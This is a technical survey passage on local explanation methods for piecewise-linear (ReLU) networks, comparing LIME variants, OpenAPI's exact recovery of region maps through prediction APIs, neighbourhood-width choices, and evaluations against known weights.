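When the surrogate is fitted to probabilities instead of logits, a region's weight no longer depends only on the chance of landing in it, because the slope of the probability varies within a region. Regions where the network is unsure also count more. With two classes, the probability's slope is the logit's slope times p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.0066 at a logit of 5, so a copy with a logit of 5 counts about a thirty-eighth as much as one with a logit of 0.

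Standard LIME departs furthest from the identity because its features are either on or off. Han and colleagues note that their analysis of continuous noise does not extend to such features, which have no gradient. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for images, when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally, the weight on a superpixel approaches the average output when it is visible minus the average output when it is hidden, with the other superpixels switched on and off at random.

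For a continuous network, that difference is also an average of the superpixel's integrated gradients over many paths. Each path restores the superpixel while the others stay shown or hidden. The paths can cross many regions, and most paths run far from the original image because about half of the other superpixels are typically hidden.

The running example shows the effect with a single feature. Suppose x = 1.9 and switching the feature off sets it to 0. The output is 0.1 with the feature on and 0 with it off, so the on/off weight is 0.1. This is the net change as x goes from 0 to 1.9, over which the output rises by 1 and then falls by 0.9. The exact slope at 1.9 is −1, and C-LIME with a width of 0.1 also gives −1.00, because almost every copy lands in the same region as the input.

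## Shrinking the neighbourhood until it fits in one region

A linear fit to Gaussian samples averages the maps of the regions that the samples reach. If every sample lands in the same region, the fit returns that region's map exactly. Sampling could therefore recover the formula that OpenBox and Re3 compute from the weights, without access to the weights. But it is hard to know how close to the input the samples must be, because regions differ greatly in size, an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, and someone who can only query the model does not know where the boundaries are.

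Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), several of whom also developed OpenBox, solve this problem in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*. Their method, OpenAPI, is for models that a company offers through an API, where users can submit inputs and get predictions but cannot see the weights or training data.

### How OpenAPI works

An API for a classifier usually returns probabilities, so OpenAPI first converts them into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities, which is linear plus a constant within a region. For classes c and k,

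ln(p_c / p_k) = D·x + B,

where D is the difference between the two classes' rows of W(x) and B is the difference between their constants. With d input features, D contains d unknown weights and B is one more unknown. Each query to the model gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns.

The input and d other points from its region would therefore be enough to work out D and B. But d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns nearly always have a solution, so finding one doesn't show that the points share a region. In the running example, the log-odds are 0.9 at an input of 0.9 and 0.5 at an input of 1.5. The line through these two points has a slope of −0.67, which is not the slope of any region. Cong and colleagues prove that if even one point comes from a region with a different formula, the solution is wrong with probability 1 for at least one pair of classes.

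OpenAPI adds one more point as a check:

1. Draw d + 1 random points from a cube centred on the input, extending a distance r from it along every feature. At the start, r is 1.
2. Query the model at each point, and write one equation for each point and one for the input, which makes d + 2 equations.
3. If a single D and B satisfy all d + 2 equations, accept them.
4. If not, throw the points away, halve r and start again.

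With more than two classes, the same queries provide the equations for every pair of classes. To explain class c, OpenAPI averages D over all the other classes, which gives one set of weights for c against the rest. OpenAPI cannot recover the separate rows of W(x), because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For the running example at x = 0.9, there is one feature, so each round draws two points. This table compares OpenAPI with a straight line fitted to unlimited samples from the same range:

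| r | Range sampled | Slope of the fitted line | R² of the fitted line | Chance that OpenAPI accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 to 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 49% |
| 0.125 | 0.775 to 1.025 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 81% |
| 0.0625 | 0.8375 to 0.9625 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

OpenAPI accepts the sample when both points fall between 0 and 1, and it then returns a slope of exactly 1, even if the sampling range extends past the region's boundary. The fitted line has that slope only when the whole range is inside the region.

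### Why one extra equation is enough

Any d + 1 of the d + 2 points determine a single formula, just as two points determine a line and three points a plane, unless they happen to line up, which has probability zero for random points. OpenAPI drew the remaining point independently of the others, so that point had no influence on the formula. If its region had a different formula, the two formulas could give the same value only on a flat surface with no volume, where a random point has zero probability of landing. So if the point fits the first formula, its region must have that same formula. The same argument applies to each sampled point.

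The input needs separate treatment because the user chose it. Cong and colleagues assume that it comes from a continuous distribution, so it has zero probability of lying on a boundary. This is reasonable for measurements such as temperature, but less so for images, in which many pixels are exactly 0. If a service replaced negative pixel values with 0 before running the network, every black pixel would put the input on a boundary. No cube centred on the input, however small, would then fit inside one region. A user could avoid this problem by sampling only values that the service does not change.

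Acceptance shows that the sampled points share a formula, but not that the entire cube does. This distinction hardly matters when there are many features. A 784-pixel image needs 785 sampled points per round. If 1% of the cube lay in regions with other formulas, all 785 points would miss those regions only about once in 2,700 rounds.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer has to allow some rounding error when it checks whether the equations agree, and many services round their outputs far more coarsely. Suppose the running example's API rounded probabilities to four decimal places. Near x = 0.9, this would put an error of up to 0.00024 in each log-odds value. The error in the slope could then reach 0.05 for two points 0.01 apart, and 0.5 for two points 0.001 apart. OpenAPI needs these probabilities, so it can't be used on an API that returns only the winning class.

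### Tests on digits and clothing

In 2019, Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both datasets contain 28-by-28 images in ten classes, and the team scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1. For each dataset they trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and a logistic model tree, which is a decision tree with a separate logistic regression in each leaf. The networks correctly classified 86.5% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST and 97.1% in MNIST.

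These models are much larger than the ten-unit networks in the OpenBox paper, but their true weights are still available for checking, from OpenBox for the networks and from the regression in each leaf for the trees. LIME could not process all 10,000 test images within 24 hours, so the team used 1,000 from each dataset.

They compared OpenAPI with four methods that sample at a fixed distance:

- the naive method, which solves d + 1 equations without the extra check
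- ZOO, which moves one pixel at a time up and down and measures the change
- LIME with plain linear regression
- LIME with ridge regression.

All four methods used log-odds, so none had to fit a straight line to the softmax curve. Each was run at distances of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸.

Error was the sum of the absolute differences between the recovered and true weights. OpenAPI had the lowest error for both kinds of model on both datasets. The errors of the naive method, ZOO and plain linear regression rose sharply once the distance passed a critical value, and also rose when the distance was extremely small. Ridge regression had large errors throughout.

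Cong and colleagues also checked whether each method's samples stayed in the input's region. At a distance of 10⁻⁴, ZOO's samples all stayed in the region for every image when the model was a tree. When it was a network, at least one sample fell outside the region for 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits. Cong and colleagues correctly conclude that no fixed distance is safe for every model and input, but 10⁻⁴ was small enough for ZOO on at least 99% of the images. OpenAPI's more important advantage is that its user finds out when the distance was too large.

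### The cost of an exact answer

Explaining the networks' predictions took an average of 10.3 rounds per image on Fashion-MNIST and 10.8 on MNIST. Each round uses 785 new queries, so one explanation took about 8,100 queries on Fashion-MNIST and 8,500 on MNIST. The trees, which have larger regions, needed 6.0 and 8.6 rounds, or about 4,700 and 6,800 queries. LIME uses 1,000 queries per image by default. Someone with the network's weights could get the same answer from a single forward pass and some matrix multiplication.

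Most of these queries sample cubes that are far too large. Since r halves after every failed round, it is about 1/630 for a run that ends in round 10.3 and about 1/890 for one that ends in round 10.8. Starting at 10⁻⁴ instead of 1 would probably be enough to finish most images in one round, and the extra equation would detect the failures. However, a smaller cube makes the answer more vulnerable to rounding.

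The final cube extends only a little over a thousandth of the pixel range in each direction. An ordinary greyscale image has 256 brightness levels, so changing one pixel by one level moves it by about 0.004 of that range, which takes the image outside the cube. An API that accepts only ordinary image files therefore could not receive the samples. The region may extend much further than the cube in some directions, but OpenAPI does not measure how far.

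Larger inputs make the method impractical. For Inception V3, every round would need 268,204 new queries, as many as C-LIME needs in total. The coefficient matrix would have about 72 billion entries and take up about 575 gigabytes in double precision.

### What the other two tests measure

Cong and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test from the OpenBox paper, which compares each image's explanation with that of the most similar test image. The two explanations were more alike with OpenAPI than with any of three gradient-based methods, which had access to the network's weights. Of those three, integrated gradients came closest to matching OpenAPI.

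That lead comes from what the methods explain, not from sampling, because OpenAPI recovers differences between rows of W(x), which anyone with the network's weights can compute directly. Cong and colleagues say that gradient methods give different weights to inputs in the same region. This is true of the gradient of a probability, which changes with the predicted probabilities, but not of the gradient of a logit. Gradient methods applied to log-odds would have given the same weights as OpenAPI, except where they also multiply the gradient by the input or average it along a path.

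In the feature-alteration test, the team ranked each image's pixels by the size of their weights and changed up to 200 of them, one at a time. They set pixels with positive weights to 0 and pixels with negative weights to 1, which should make the predicted class less likely. In most comparisons, changing the pixels that OpenAPI ranked highest lowered confidence and flipped labels more than changing those the other methods ranked highest. LIME did worse than most of the gradient methods, and saliency maps, which discard the signs of the weights, did worst.

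These changes are hundreds of times larger than the final cube, so they test the exact map far outside the area where OpenAPI verified it. The good result suggests that the weights of one tiny region still point in a useful direction further away, at least on these networks. The changes do not test whether the weights are exact, which the comparison with OpenBox had already settled.

### Why shrinking LIME's neighbourhood fails

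Ridge regression prevents a LIME user from getting the same result by reducing the width, because its penalty on large weights stays the same while the variation in the samples shrinks. When every sample is very close to the input, the outputs are nearly equal, and the fit that minimises the penalised error is nearly constant, with weights close to zero. Cong and colleagues found this when they inspected the failed ridge models.

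Ridge regression shrinks the fitted weights more as the neighbourhood gets smaller. Points spread evenly within a distance h of the input have a variance of h²/3 in each feature. With 1,000 equally weighted samples and the LIME package's penalty of 1, the shrinkage formula implies that the fit keeps about 3% of each weight at h = 10⁻² and about three millionths at h = 10⁻⁴. If the user divides the perturbations by h before fitting and converts the weights back afterwards, the penalty has the same small effect at every width.

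For images, LIME's kernel can cause the same collapse. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a version of LIME that gives a copy with k hidden superpixels a weight of exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 0.25, hiding one superpixel reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷. If the image has 20 superpixels, only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have fewer than two hidden. With 2,048 copies, the altered copies have an expected total weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, against a penalty of 1. On ResNet18, an image network, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

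The LIME package's default kernel width for images is also 0.25, but its default cosine distance makes this a wide neighbourhood. The collapse that Tan and colleagues describe therefore affects users who measure distance by counting hidden superpixels or choose a much narrower kernel, but not those who keep the default settings.

One version of GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so that every copy has equal weight. It hides each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). At σ = 0.25 that is about one in nine million, so all 2,048 copies would almost certainly be identical to the original image. Equal weights remove the conflict with the penalty, but the gap between the original and the nearest altered image remains. GLIME's other versions add continuous noise instead, so their samples can be as close to the original as the user wants.

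### Why plain regression works better, up to a point

Linear regression without a penalty does not collapse, and in the OpenAPI experiments it was far more accurate than ridge regression. If all the samples lie in one region, plain least squares on log-odds returns the exact weights, just as solving the equations does. Both methods can also show that the samples share a formula. For least squares, this requires at least d + 2 random points and a fit that passes through all of them to within rounding error.

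Cong and colleagues reject the idea of shrinking a surrogate's neighbourhood until the fit is perfect, because numerical methods such as gradient descent never quite reach the exact solution. That objection does not apply to least squares, which can be solved directly. Their own method, OpenAPI, is in effect LIME without the penalty; it explains log-odds, samples the raw features and narrows its neighbourhood until the error is zero.

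Even without a penalty, very small neighbourhoods make the equations ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the outputs become large errors in the weights. A slope is a difference in output divided by a distance. If the outputs have rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷, which is typical of single-precision arithmetic, the error in the slope is around 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 10⁻², 10⁻³ at 10⁻⁴, and 10 at 10⁻⁸, where the estimated slope may be entirely rounding error.

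Confident predictions make this worse. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 20 and its API returns only the probability of the positive class. That probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, a difference too small for single precision to represent, so the API returns exactly 1. Every nearby point also gives 1, and the log-odds cannot be computed. Cong and colleagues attribute the renewed rise in errors at the smallest distances to this saturation of the softmax and to ill-conditioning.

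The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough to fit in one region but large enough that rounding errors don't spoil the result. OpenAPI starts with a large cube and shrinks it until it reaches a size that works, so it seldom uses a cube much smaller than it needs.

### Choosing the width by other criteria

*Is this the Right Neighborhood?* (2022) describes the same two dangers for methods like LIME, using deep ReLU networks as its example. A narrow neighbourhood makes the fit ill-conditioned, and a wide one spans several linear pieces. The paper proposes an adaptive sampling scheme designed to recover the behaviour near the input over a range of starting widths. In experiments on real data, the scheme needed significantly fewer samples and queries than competing methods, and its explanations were faithful and stable across widths. It is meant to give a good local approximation, whereas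 OpenAPI searches for equations that agree exactly.

Gaudel and colleagues designed S-LIME to work with narrow neighbourhoods by fading superpixels instead of switching them off. If S-LIME explains a logit of a ReLU network and fades superpixels to black, a narrow enough neighbourhood fits in one region. Each superpixel's weight then approaches the sum of its pixels' values, each multiplied by that pixel's exact weight.

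S-LIME still leaves the choice of width to the user, and picking the width with the highest R² only partly solves this. In the table for the running example, R² rises as the range shrinks and reaches 1 when the whole range is inside the region. It stays at 1 for every smaller range, so it can show that a neighbourhood is small enough but can't distinguish between sizes within the region. A user who accepts an R² of 0.99 would get a slope of 0.94 instead of 1. That may be close enough, but with many features, one of the weights could have a larger error even when R² is close to 1.

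Fitting error is an even less reliable guide. Shrestha and colleagues report the error of LEMON's linear fit to a neural network's probabilities at six widths. On a wine dataset with 13 features, the error fell from 0.339 at a width of 4 to 0.007 at a width of 0.1, where HF-LIME's nonlinear surrogate did no better, with an error of 0.008. On breast cancer data with 32 features, LEMON's error at that width was still 0.115, so a width small enough for a linear fit to one network was too large for the other. The error can also fall just because the outputs vary less close to the input, which would reduce the error of a constant too.

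In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view of small regions. They want an explanation to capture the main local trend and ignore fluctuations over tiny distances, which they regard as irregularities. MASALA uses the training data rather than perturbed inputs. It divides each feature's range separately into intervals where the model's predictions follow a roughly straight line, grouping points with similar local slopes, feature values and density of nearby data. It merges intervals that contain too few points or cover too little of the range, which also determines the number of intervals.

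To explain a prediction, MASALA selects the training rows that fall in the same interval as the input on every feature and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for those rows. The procedure is deterministic, so rerunning it gives the same explanation.

Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA on a gradient-boosted model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines and on a recurrent neural network that predicts the temperature at Heathrow Airport. They explained 20 test cases for each model. MASALA was more faithful than LIME and than CHILLI, a variant of LIME that draws its samples to resemble the training data. But they measured faithfulness only by the difference between the surrogate's output and the model's at the explained input. A constant equal to the model's prediction would score perfectly, so the result is weak evidence that the surrogate's weights are right.

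MASALA's intervals also differ from a ReLU network's regions. Like HF-LIME's hinges, they depend on one feature at a time, so they can only form boxes, while a network's boundaries are usually slanted. A plot of predictions against one feature mixes rows with very different values of the others. Adding features also quickly leaves many boxes without any rows. Ten features with three intervals each form 59,049 boxes, more than the roughly 46,000 rows in the engine data.

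OpenAPI and MASALA use the width for different purposes, and this affects how useful an explanation is. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call the size of the area an explanation describes its coverage, and argue that a perfectly accurate explanation of a very small area would probably be of little use. This applies to OpenAPI's final cube, which is smaller than one step of brightness, if the user wants to know what any noticeable change to the image would do. The cube's size is no drawback for a user who wants to check a hidden model's weights at a particular input.

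Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates at many widths instead of searching for one correct width. They trained a neural network on half-moons data and fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 points drawn from balls of different sizes around one input. The weight on one feature was positive in the largest ball but negative in smaller ones. As the balls shrank, the surrogate's accuracy improved, until both the accuracy and the weight had almost stopped changing. They also refitted the surrogate 500 times at each size, with 200 new points each time, to see how much of the change was sampling noise. From the whole sequence, a user can see that the feature's effect reverses with distance, which neither the exact map nor a single wide fit would reveal.

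## Which explanation is more faithful

Which explanation is most faithful often depends on the inputs used to measure faithfulness. The table below compares four explanations of the running example at x = 0.9: the exact region map and the lines that C-LIME fits at three widths with unlimited samples. Each entry is the root-mean-square error on new Gaussian samples centred on 0.9.

| Explanation | Test width 0.01 | Test width 0.1 | Test width 0.5 | Test width 1 |
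|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region map | 0.00 | 0.055 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The exact map is best at a test width of 0.01, where practically every sample falls in its region. At the other three widths, the best explanation is necessarily the line fitted at that same width, because least squares minimises this error. The exact map is only slightly worse than the best line at a width of 0.1, but its error is almost three times as large at a width of 1. The widest fit is instead less accurate close to the input. It passes through 0.30 at x = 0.9, where the network outputs 0.90.

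### Eight methods in one framework

Han and colleagues build a general framework around this dependence, which they call local function approximation. An explanation is the simple model g, from a chosen family, that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where ξ is random noise that alters the input x, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g at the altered input. The average loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. (For losses that compare gradients, they need to agree only up to a constant.)

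Eight well-known methods fit this description, and all of them use a linear g. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP's values with a weighted linear fit, occlusion removes one feature at a time, and gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | gradients |
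| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, width shrinking to zero | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | gradients |
| LIME | random features set to zero, closer copies favoured | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, weighted by a formula from game theory | outputs |
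| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | changes in output |

For a logit of a ReLU network, the gradient row gives the weights of the exact region map. The exact map is therefore the best linear fit as the neighbourhood shrinks to the input. The LIME row describes an idealised LIME that sets features to zero, which the LIME package does not do by default for tabular data.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by checking what each returns when the model is linear, f(x) = w·x. Methods that add noise return w, while methods that multiply the input or switch features off return each weight times its feature's value. On this basis, they recommend added noise for continuous features and on/off methods for binary ones. The test is a little unfair to the methods that return weight times value, since that product correctly measures a different quantity, the feature's contribution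 compared with a value of zero.

A better reason to avoid on/off copies for continuous features is that they leave out every value between the two settings, as in the running example at x = 1.9. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a sine wave that is zero at both settings.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

From the framework, Han and colleagues derive a theorem that no explanation is faithful everywhere unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let

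d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over all inputs of the loss between f and g).

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst-case loss of the best simple model in the family G. If an explanation has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, then by the theorem its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

The proof defines x_adv as the input where the explanation's loss is largest. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to x_adv, with points drawn evenly along it. The largest loss on that line is the loss at x_adv. This is at least d(f, G), because the explanation is a model in G and every model in G has a worst-case loss of at least d(f, G).

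In the running example, the line with the smallest worst-case error for inputs between −1 and 3 is 0.5 − 0.25x, which is off by at most 0.75. The exact map at x = 0.9 matches the network for inputs from 0 to 1, but at x = 3 it gives 3, while the network outputs −1.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that every linear explanation of a nonlinear model fails somewhere, but not that all explanations are equally good. The second neighbourhood, where the explanation fails, may consist of inputs that nobody cares about. The theorem also concerns the largest loss, so an explanation can fail because of a single point even if its average loss is tiny. Han and colleagues themselves point out that there is a best linear fit once the neighbourhood and the loss are fixed. For squared error, this fit is unique if no feature in the samples is an exact linear combination of the others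 and a constant.

A user who has chosen a neighbourhood can measure which explanation is most faithful there. Han and colleagues recommend measuring this on perturbed copies of the input that were not used to fit the surrogate, because a surrogate can overfit a small sample. They know of no LIME implementation that holds out copies for this test.

### Testing eight methods on two kinds of change

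Han and colleagues tested the theorem's implications on two tables of continuous features. The World Health Organization table has 2,938 rows and 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The table from the credit-scoring company FICO has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit and 24 features for predicting whether the applicant kept up with payments. For each table, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units. The credit networks use ReLU, while the life-expectancy networks use tanh, whose smooth curve gives them no linear regions.

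The experiment covered 100 test inputs for each model. Methods that sample used 1,000 perturbed copies per explanation. For each explanation, the experiment altered the k lowest-ranked features, either by setting them to zero or by adding Gaussian noise, and measured how much the prediction changed. A good explanation should rank unimportant features lowest, so the change should be small.

On the three-layer life-expectancy network, Han and colleagues found that LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when they set features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. They found the same pattern on the credit data, on the other models, and when they altered the highest-ranked features instead.

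Much of this pattern would appear even in a model with only one region. In the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 0.9), on/off methods rank x₂ higher because setting it to zero changes the output by 0.9, while setting x₁ to zero changes it by 0.3. Gradients rank x₁ higher because adding noise to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to x₂.

The networks were also fairly close to linear. All three credit networks classified 75% of test cases correctly, against 74% for logistic regression, and the three-layer life-expectancy network's mean squared error was only 16% below that of linear regression. The experiment shows convincingly that the type of change used in a test can determine which method does better. It is much weaker evidence on whether to average across regions, since the gradient, which does not average, and SmoothGrad, which does, were on the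 same side of the comparison.

### Tests with known weights

Another way to judge an explanation is to compare its weights with weights known to be correct. OpenAPI's evaluation did this, whereas OpenBox's exactness test compared only outputs. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes this kind of weight comparison for two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose feature scores add up to the log-odds. It applies LIME and SHAP to the log-odds so that they aren't penalized for a mismatch between probabilities and log-odds.

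In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang test LIME and KernelSHAP on ReLU networks, using the exact linear map of each region as the ground truth. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on the German Credit data (1,000 applicants, 20 attributes), and varied a penalty on large weights to obtain networks with 11 to 634 regions. They then used LIME and KernelSHAP, at default settings, to explain the predictions for 50 test applicants, and compared the five top-ranked features with those from the exact map.

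LIME and KernelSHAP agreed steadily less with the exact ranking as the number of regions rose. At 634 regions, LIME matched the exact ranking's feature in 12.8% of the top five places and KernelSHAP in 18.8%. Random rankings of 20 features would match in 5%. The share of places where the two methods agreed with each other on both the feature and its sign also fell, from 82.0% at 11 regions to 24.4% at 634.

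This is consistent with a wide neighbourhood mixing more and more maps, but the experiment also changes other things. A strong penalty pushes most weights towards zero and leaves a few clearly larger ones, which are easier to rank however many regions there are. Beyond about 150 regions the networks also began to overfit, so the worst scores come from networks that a careful developer would not deploy.

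In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues used ten datasets and four types of model. Besides ReLU networks, they tried three models that add up separate effects, so that each feature's contribution is known. A GAM adds one smooth curve per feature, an EBM uses step-shaped curves and some pairwise effects, and GAMI-Net uses small neural networks for the same purpose. They compared rankings with a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the datasets, their results are:

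| Model explained | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| EBM | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ReLU network | 0.80 | 0.79 |

LIME and KernelSHAP both did best on ReLU networks, although LIME's score there ranged from 0.56 on census data to 0.998 on a water-toxicity dataset. LIME scored higher than KernelSHAP on six of the ten datasets and lower on four. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable enough for high-risk decisions. The range of LIME's scores supports this conclusion, because a user who has only LIME's output can't tell whether its score for a given model would be closer to 0.56 or 0.998. But an average of 0.80 is fairly high, and for small, penalised ReLU networks the default surrogates often ranked the features nearly correctly.

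The choice of score also matters. On the toxicity data, LIME's rankings for the GAM have a tau of −0.04, which suggests no relationship to the true rankings. The same rankings score 0.60 on rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places. Part of the difference arises because two full rankings of the same nine features must overlap increasingly towards the bottom of the list.

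### Does the ground truth decide the question in advance?

Using the region's weights as the ground truth largely decides the comparison in advance. The exact map scores perfectly by definition, and the test can only measure how far LIME is from the gradient. It can't show whether an explanation should report the gradient. If the best linear fit at σ = 1 were the ground truth instead, the exact map would have the wrong sign at x = 0.9.

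Even a perfect surrogate for a linear model could score lower if it ranks features by a different quantity than the exact method does. Sun and colleagues do not specify whether their exact rankings for ReLU networks use the weights or the weights times the features' values, and for 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9) those two rankings are opposites. Default LIME ranks by a third quantity because it groups feature values into bins. Some of the disagreement could therefore appear even in a network with a single linear region.

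There are still good reasons to use the region's weights. Gaudel and colleagues argue that when the user has not named another input for comparison, the gradient is a desirable target because it has a well-defined meaning, namely each feature's contribution to the rate of change at x. It also leaves the user nothing to tune, whereas using a neighbourhood always involves choosing one.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, defends comparing explanations with the known weights of an interpretable model, because in other evaluations a model's error can be mistaken for a flaw in the explanation. Suppose LIME ranks a bird's body as the most important part of a photograph, a tester hides the body, and the network still answers "bird". The tester may blame LIME, but the network may simply be giving a confident wrong answer to a strange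 picture. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and finds it in every other common type of evaluation.

The blame problem is serious for anyone using explanations to understand the world, but less serious for faithfulness. If an explanation is meant to describe what the network does when parts of an image are hidden, it should predict the network's output on the resulting strange image, even if that output is unreasonable. The tester's main difficulty is deciding whether such images belong in the neighbourhood.

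A similar confusion arises with suppressor variables, which don't predict the outcome by themselves but help a model remove noise from another feature. If x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, a good model computes x₁ − x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give such features nonzero importance, a false positive in the title's terms. The exact map gives x₂ a weight of −1, which correctly describes the model because changing x₂ changes the output. The weight would be wrong only if read as a claim that x₂ is associated with the outcome.

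Scoring predictions on new samples doesn't require a set of true weights, but it does require a choice of neighbourhood. Shrestha and colleagues used the surrogates' own neighbourhood and found that HF-LIME beat LIME and LEMON by a statistically significant margin on every dataset. Using that neighbourhood is fair when comparing surrogates that share a purpose. In the same test, an exact map would usually do badly with a wide neighbourhood and well with a narrow one, as in the table for the running example.

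### What a reader can learn from an explanation

An explanation that only repeats the network's output at x is perfectly faithful but useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) therefore ask, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, what an explanation lets a reader rule out.

The reader starts with a class of functions F that the model might belong to. After seeing the prediction at x, the reader can discard every function that gives a different output there, which leaves F_predict. After seeing the explanation, the reader can also discard every function that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a random sample of inputs on which some function in F_predict gives outputs that no function in F_explain can match.

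By their main theorem on gradients, whether gradients are informative depends on how fast they can change. They are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the slopes have a known bound, and for the class of all polynomials. They become informative if the slopes and their rate of change both have known bounds, or if the polynomials have bounded degree and coefficients.

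The proof of the negative part starts with any function g in F_predict and any finite sample. It takes a ball around x small enough to contain none of the sampled points, and changes g only inside that ball so that it has the reported gradient at x. The new function fits the explanation and gives the same outputs as g on the sample, so the explanation rules out none of the possible outputs on the sample. This construction fails when the gradient can change only slowly, because a different gradient at x then also changes the outputs nearby.

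The theorem covers differentiable functions, but the same construction works for ReLU networks of unlimited size, since they can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. A reader who knows the weights at x but not the size of the region can't be sure of the output at any other input. If the explanation also includes the region's boundaries, the map determines the output throughout a region with positive volume, which is enough to make the explanation informative.

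Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions that are linear on each cell of a known grid. They prove the same for smooth functions with limited slopes, if the gradients come with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. For a ReLU network, the radius could be the distance to the nearest boundary, because the gradient is constant within that distance. This is a strong argument for reporting the boundaries with the weights, as OpenBox does.

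One of their negative examples favours averaging. It concerns functions that stay within ε of a linear function but may have fine wiggles. The gradient at x is uninformative for this class because a wiggle can give it almost any value. But these wiggles barely change C-LIME's weights, as the earlier zigzag example showed. If ε is much smaller than σ and the function stays within ε of the linear function wherever the samples fall, the weights stay close to the underlying slope and rule out nearly every other slope.

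Günther and colleagues list LIME and SmoothGrad as variants of the gradient. Their negative results extend to anything that can be computed from the gradient at x, but an average over a neighbourhood can't be computed from that gradient alone. Averaging still does not help for the class of all continuous functions, because for any finite sample, one can keep the outputs at the sampled points fixed and change the function between them until the average matches the reported value.

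The definition counts only what a reader can deduce with certainty, so someone who thinks the function is unlikely to have fine wiggles may learn more from a gradient than the theorem allows. It also does not measure how much an explanation reveals, so a fact about a tiny region counts as much as a fact about a large one. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful clues when debugging. Their framework covers tabular data. They also prove that, for rich classes of functions, collecting any finite number of explanations does not solve the problem.

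### Linear explanations with a guarantee

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for linear explanations whose errors have a proven limit. They code each input as d yes-or-no features, each +1 or −1, and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w that must reproduce the prediction exactly, so that w·x = f(x), which they call anchoring. It must also use at most k features, because people struggle to follow more than four or five interacting ones.

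In one example, a bank sets a loan rate of 8%. In a two-feature explanation of that rate, a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

An exact region map always satisfies the anchoring condition if the constant counts as a feature, but it usually has too many weights. C-LIME's fitted line generally does not pass through the model's prediction. Forcing the line through it would not change the slope, because the noise averages to zero. In the running example with σ = 0.5, this constraint would raise the error over the neighbourhood from 0.28 to 0.41.

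The neighbourhood consists of copies in which each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^κ). A larger κ means fewer flips. Koriche and colleagues define two errors over these copies:

- The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all copies z.
- The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those copies that the explanation scores the same as the input, meaning that w·z = w·x.

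In the loan example, the relevance error shows how much the bank's actual rates vary among applicants to whom the explanation gives 8%. Minimising it directly is out of reach for ReLU networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard, which means that it combines a hard search over sets of features with a hard counting problem for each set. Instead, they prove that for every anchored explanation with at most k features,

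relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−κ))^k × fidelity error.

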